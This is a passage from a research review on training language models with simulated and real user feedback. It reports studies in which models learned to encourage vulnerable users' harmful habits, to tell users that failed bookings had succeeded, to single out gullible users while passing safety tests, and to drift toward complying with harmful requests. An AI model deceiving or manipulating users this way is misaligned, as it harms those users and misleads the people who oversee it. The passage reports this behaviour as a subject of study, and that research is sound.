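| Imitation, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A perfect simulator would score 50%, because the two messages would be equally convincing. People chose the simulated message 57% of the time, which suggests the simulator had learned what readers expect of a user, and that may differ from what the user does. Plain imitation had already reached 49% on the PRISM conversations, so there was little room for improvement on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was usually better than people at spotting the real message, also had the lowest accuracy against the simulator trained with Turing rewards.

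### Does sounding like someone mean choosing like them?

In one test item, a user had just read a summary of events in Israel. In one candidate message, the user asked why the government was deploying more security forces if they weren't working. In the other, the user asked how long a war would last. The same person could have written either. Neither message shows whether that person would prefer a cautious or a blunt answer, which is what a developer would want the simulator to predict.

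Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a few notes on someone's habits are enough to imitate their manner, but that matching the content of their messages is harder. In one configuration, the simulated chat messages scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity to what the person actually wrote. When the simulator received the short persona without the past conversations, its messages seemed about as human as before but matched the content of the real ones less well.

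PRISM-X offers further evidence that making a simulated user's messages more natural is not enough. In the judging version, GPT-4o missed the favourite in 60% of rounds. It wrote no messages to the assistants in that version, so unnatural messages cannot explain the misses.

HumanLM comes closer to simulating preferences, because a person's values and stance affect which answers they like. Its largest relative gain was on book reviews, where it scored 18.5, compared with 13.6 for the best alternative. Reviewers do judge quality, but they assess one book rather than choose between two answers.

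A direct test would be easy to run because the PRISM data that Wang and colleagues used include each participant's ratings as well as their messages. A trained simulator could predict which of two answers a new participant had rated higher. It would have to beat the 65.8% that Chen and colleagues achieved with no personal information, which may be hard with only about six conversations per person.

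### Testing personalised agents with invented preferences

Simulated users are useful for testing personalisation because the researcher chooses their preferences and can check whether an assistant has found them. *PrefIx*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to agents that carry out tasks with software tools. It defines 31 preferences about how an agent should work. For example, one user wants to confirm every action, another wants the agent to proceed without asking, and a third wants to approve related actions together.

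GPT-4.1 plays a user who has one of these preferences and a task to complete. It must show the preference through its behaviour without stating it. For example, a user who dislikes confirmations becomes impatient when the agent asks for one. Li and colleagues tested four agents under two conditions. In the adapted condition, each agent received an earlier conversation from which it could infer the preference. In the baseline condition, it received general instructions and no history.

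The same four models then judged the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, using the assigned preference and a list of the actions it called for. With the history, the average score for fitting the preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88, a gain of 18.5%, and scores for user experience rose by 7.6%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, the fit score rose by 32.2%, compared with 4.1% for Kimi K2.

The history may not explain the whole gain, because only the adapted agents were told that unnecessary explanations and requests for confirmation would count against them. This warning could have made them less annoying even if they had inferred nothing about the user.

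Five volunteers also rated 20 of the tasks, and their scores for preference fit correlated with the judges' at 0.75. This supports the judges' reading of the conversations, but it does not show that real people with these preferences would behave like the users GPT-4.1 played or be satisfied by the listed actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may vary less than real ones, and that they tested one preference at a time, whereas real preferences can conflict.

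### When training and testing share a simulator

Li and colleagues plan to use the score for preference fit as a reward in training. Other researchers already train assistants with simulated users. The assistant talks to a simulated user, and either that user or a judge scores the conversation. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score higher. If researchers evaluate the assistant with the same simulator, the result is circular, because any mistake in the simulator affects both the training and the test.

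Testing an assistant on simulated people can't show how often their preferences differ from those of the humans they represent. If an assistant learns to predict exactly which answer the simulated people will prefer, it will be right 100% of the time when tested on them. But if they match their human counterparts only as often as GPT-4o did when judging real transcripts, the assistant will be right about the humans 40% of the time.

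The problem can arise even when nobody reuses a model. In *PrefIx*, the simulated users, the agents' instructions and the judges' criteria all draw on one scheme of preferences and matching actions. An agent can do well by learning that scheme, whether or not it describes real people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested with human participants how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training to imitate people's messages in WildChat. Judges who could see the user's goal scored each conversation, and the assistant learned from these scores through reinforcement learning.

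The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards from conversations with that model. But when 283 people compared it with the untrained assistant, it won only 50.6% of the time, while the assistant trained with the imitator of real users won 58.1%. An automated benchmark ranked the two assistants in the same order but gave them higher win rates, 55.4% and 68.4%. Adding personas to the role-playing model narrowed the gap between the two assistants on the benchmark but didn't close it, and using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain.

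Suh and colleagues' simulators represented users in general. Imitating real messages is useful even if it doesn't reveal an individual's preferences, because an assistant that has practised with vague or abrupt messages is better prepared for the people who write them.

They also suggest an easy check for circularity: test each assistant with simulators it did not train with. The assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when paired with the imitator of real users, while the assistant trained with that imitator also did well with role-playing models. The check exposed the same weakness as the human study. It can still miss faults that the simulators share, and in the main experiment all the simulators came from the same underlying model.

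## Repeated training on user reactions

Developers who train a model on users' reactions usually do so more than once. Cursor and Meta, for example, repeat the process with every new version. Each version writes the answers that users react to next, so an error in one round can affect the data for every later round. Researchers have tested this repeated training with simulated users and found several ways it can go wrong. Some users reward harmful answers, developers mistake politeness for success, and a model can become less safe even when all its feedback is harmless.

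### Users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the approval of simulated users. Thanks to earlier safety training, nearly all of its answers were acceptable at the start. It worked in four settings:

- a therapy chatbot for people tempted by, for example, alcohol, gambling or theft
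- a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, which users could not see
- a general assistant for people wondering whether to try something risky, such as smoking
- a general assistant for people whose political questions revealed their own views

Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. From each batch of 160 conversations, Williams and colleagues labelled the ten highest-rated as good and the ten lowest-rated as bad. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, a relative of DPO. The new version then held the next batch of conversations.

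At first, every simulated user rewarded the wrong responses, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged people's destructive habits, the booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the general assistant left out the risks when people asked about trying something dangerous.

Real users vary more than this, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning they approved of encouragement that would harm them. The model received notes on each user, describing the gameable ones as easily persuaded and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

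Whether targeting pays depends on how well the model can recognise these users. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If q is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more than caution when

4q > 5(1 − q)

which means when q is above 56%. With no information about the user, q is 2% and caution wins. Now suppose the notes contain a phrase that describes 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. For a user with that phrase, q is 65%, so encouragement wins. If the phrase fits 5% of the others, q is only 27% and caution wins again. Targeting a very small group therefore takes a very reliable clue. The notes in the experiment provided one by design, but real users' histories may not.

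The model also learned to target people by a clue unrelated to gullibility, their favourite colour, when it happened to separate gameable users from the others. In another test, half the users were gameable and nothing distinguished them at the start, so the model had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users.

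Targeted harm is hard to detect. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was obvious partly because many people saw it. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their models, even those trained only on gameable users often scored no worse than before training. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

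Remedies had mixed results. Adding examples from safety datasets did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. The added examples did improve scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

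### When training on approval does less harm

Later work shows that the outcome depends on the model and the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. The training method compared five answers to the same prompt. This gives rare harmful answers less influence than picking the extremes from 160 conversations does. A model has to produce a harmful answer fairly often before this method can reinforce it.

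Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users became than the answers to others. In the therapy setting, this gap shrank with model size (a rank correlation of −0.84), and some models showed almost no harm. In the advice and political settings, the gap grew with model size (0.81 and 0.72). Further tests linked this reversal to two features: instructions to act as a therapist, which seemed to make larger models more cautious, and subtle hints, such as a user's wish for approval, which larger models were better at exploiting.

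Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, so size alone did not prevent harmful behaviour. Models could also earn approval without being harmful, since asking the user a question raised ratings in both the therapy and advice settings.

It is hard to tell in advance which models will go wrong. Neither their answers before training nor most standard safety tests predicted which ones would. A sycophancy test was a strong predictor, but only in the advice setting.

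### Drift without bad feedback

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that a model can become less safe even when no user asks for or prefers harmful answers. They used self-distillation, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did to learn from users' next messages. The teacher is the model when it sees an extra message, such as a user's comment, and the student is the same model trained to match the teacher without seeing that message. The updated model takes both roles in the next round, so the teacher changes too.

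The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. Another model played two friendly users, one enthusiastic and one practical. In one version of the experiment, they praised each answer, for example by thanking the model for a clear refusal. In the other, they stated a harmless style preference before the model answered. They were instructed to accept refusals.

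Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested Qwen3 14B on 440 other harmful requests. It complied with 31% of them before training, up to 55% after training with praise and up to 64% after training with style wishes. Replacing the simulated user with a fixed phrase could raise compliance more. With a one-word compliment, compliance reached 97% for Qwen3 14B and 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. The models trained on fixed phrases did as well as before at maths and following instructions, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

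Abdel Sadek and colleagues took these figures from the training round with the most harmful behaviour, after excluding versions of the model that had begun to write nonsense.

Several controls, mostly with fixed phrases, help to narrow down the cause:

- Adding the harmless phrases to the prompt without any training did not make the original models more compliant.
- Training a model to imitate its own first, safe answers slightly lowered compliance.
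- Keeping the original model as the teacher throughout did not raise compliance, so the drift depends on the teacher changing.
- The phrase "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same, so the content of the message matters.
- Randomly chosen harmless prompts caused no drift, although some harmless prompts that the researchers had specially selected did.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that small changes to the first few words of an answer build up. Suppose the extra message raises the log-odds of a compliant opening by 0.05, and the student fully catches up with the teacher in each round. If the probability starts at 1%, one round raises it to 1.05%. It stays there if the teacher is fixed, but if the updated model becomes the teacher, each round adds another 0.05 to the log-odds, and the probability reaches 60% after 100 rounds. This could also explain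 why even an irrelevant remark about owls caused drift, since the training signal from an unrelated message is close to zero but can add up over hundreds of updates.

A weakness of the experiment with praise is that the simulated users had to praise whatever the model wrote, including harmful answers once these began to appear. The version with style wishes avoids this because the user wrote before the model answered. In tests with a fixed phrase, the drift grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters.

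### The polite user who gives up

Developers can also misread users' reactions. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models attempt 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. The 127 trials lasted from six days to a year.

Most trials used a simulated online shop, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find and buy what a user wanted. Its average score on 50 separate shopping tasks started at 13 out of 100. With a judge that had access to the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. In year-long trials where the model also read the user's comments, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase before running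 out of steps.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to read users' reactions and decide which attempts had succeeded. This reader stayed fixed throughout a trial. Its second version misjudged some attempts when users were polite. In one case the shopping model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence. In three of the five trials with this reader, the shopping model learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, fell to 0–3 points and never recovered.

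Errors in reading user reactions do the most damage while the model still performs poorly. Suppose the reader accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. If the model succeeds 13% of the time, 36% of the accepted attempts are failures. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the share falls to 5%. If its success rate drops to 2%, the share rises to 80%, which makes recovery unlikely.

The third reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five trials scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. The test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp had seen the earlier failure and included an almost identical message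 in the new reader's labelling guide.

The stricter reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge with access to the true outcome. By day 60, the four successful trials had fallen to 9–22 points, although few of their training examples were failures. The cause is unknown. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day to test whether having so few examples caused the drop.

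Interpreting users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know whether the task succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer could not see the database that the model had to update, and often sincerely thanked the model after it failed. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. After training, the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. When training used true outcomes instead, the score still fell to 13%. About three quarters of those training examples came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised.

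Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, learning nothing from unclear reactions, adding verified outcomes where they exist and balancing examples across skills. The shop trials give good support for keeping failures out early. In seven trials with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those trials ended at 0–3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that trial the model never learned from any examples because none were accepted. Kongsilp has not yet tested whether balancing the examples helps.

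### Which remedy fits which failure

Kongsilp's rules about reading reactions would not have fixed the therapy chatbot. Its gameable users clearly and sincerely approved of harmful advice, so training on a perfect reading of their reactions would still have reinforced that advice. A judge of harm has to overrule such users. Verified outcomes would have helped with the booking assistant, because checking the booking system would have exposed its false claims.

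Neither remedy deals with drift under friendly feedback, where the first reactions include no wrong verdicts to remove. Developers would need to test after each round of training whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They should compare it with the original model as well as the previous version, since the change from one round may be too small to notice.

### From simulated users to real ones

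These experiments show what can happen but not how often it happens in real products. Simulated users are often more agreeable than people, and researchers choose much of their behaviour. Kongsilp's later shoppers, for example, politely gave up half the time when the model bought nothing. Real users may thank the model less often, since praise was rare in the chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined. The model would then have fewer successes to learn from, both false and real.

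Real people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe signs of this risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't show that a model could identify those users or that training on their ratings would make it target them.

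There is less evidence of drift in ordinary use. Kleine Buening and colleagues found small gains from real conversations, but their study doesn't rule out drift because it used a fixed set of old conversations, so the new models' answers could not influence later feedback. Their main benchmarks also did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

Companies can combine user feedback with other rewards or limit its influence, as Nie and colleagues did by using predicted reactions only to rank replies. But the average result of an A/B test can hide serious harm to a few people. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding such a case. The reviewer could find one sooner by starting with conversations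 about relationships or health, where such risks were more common.
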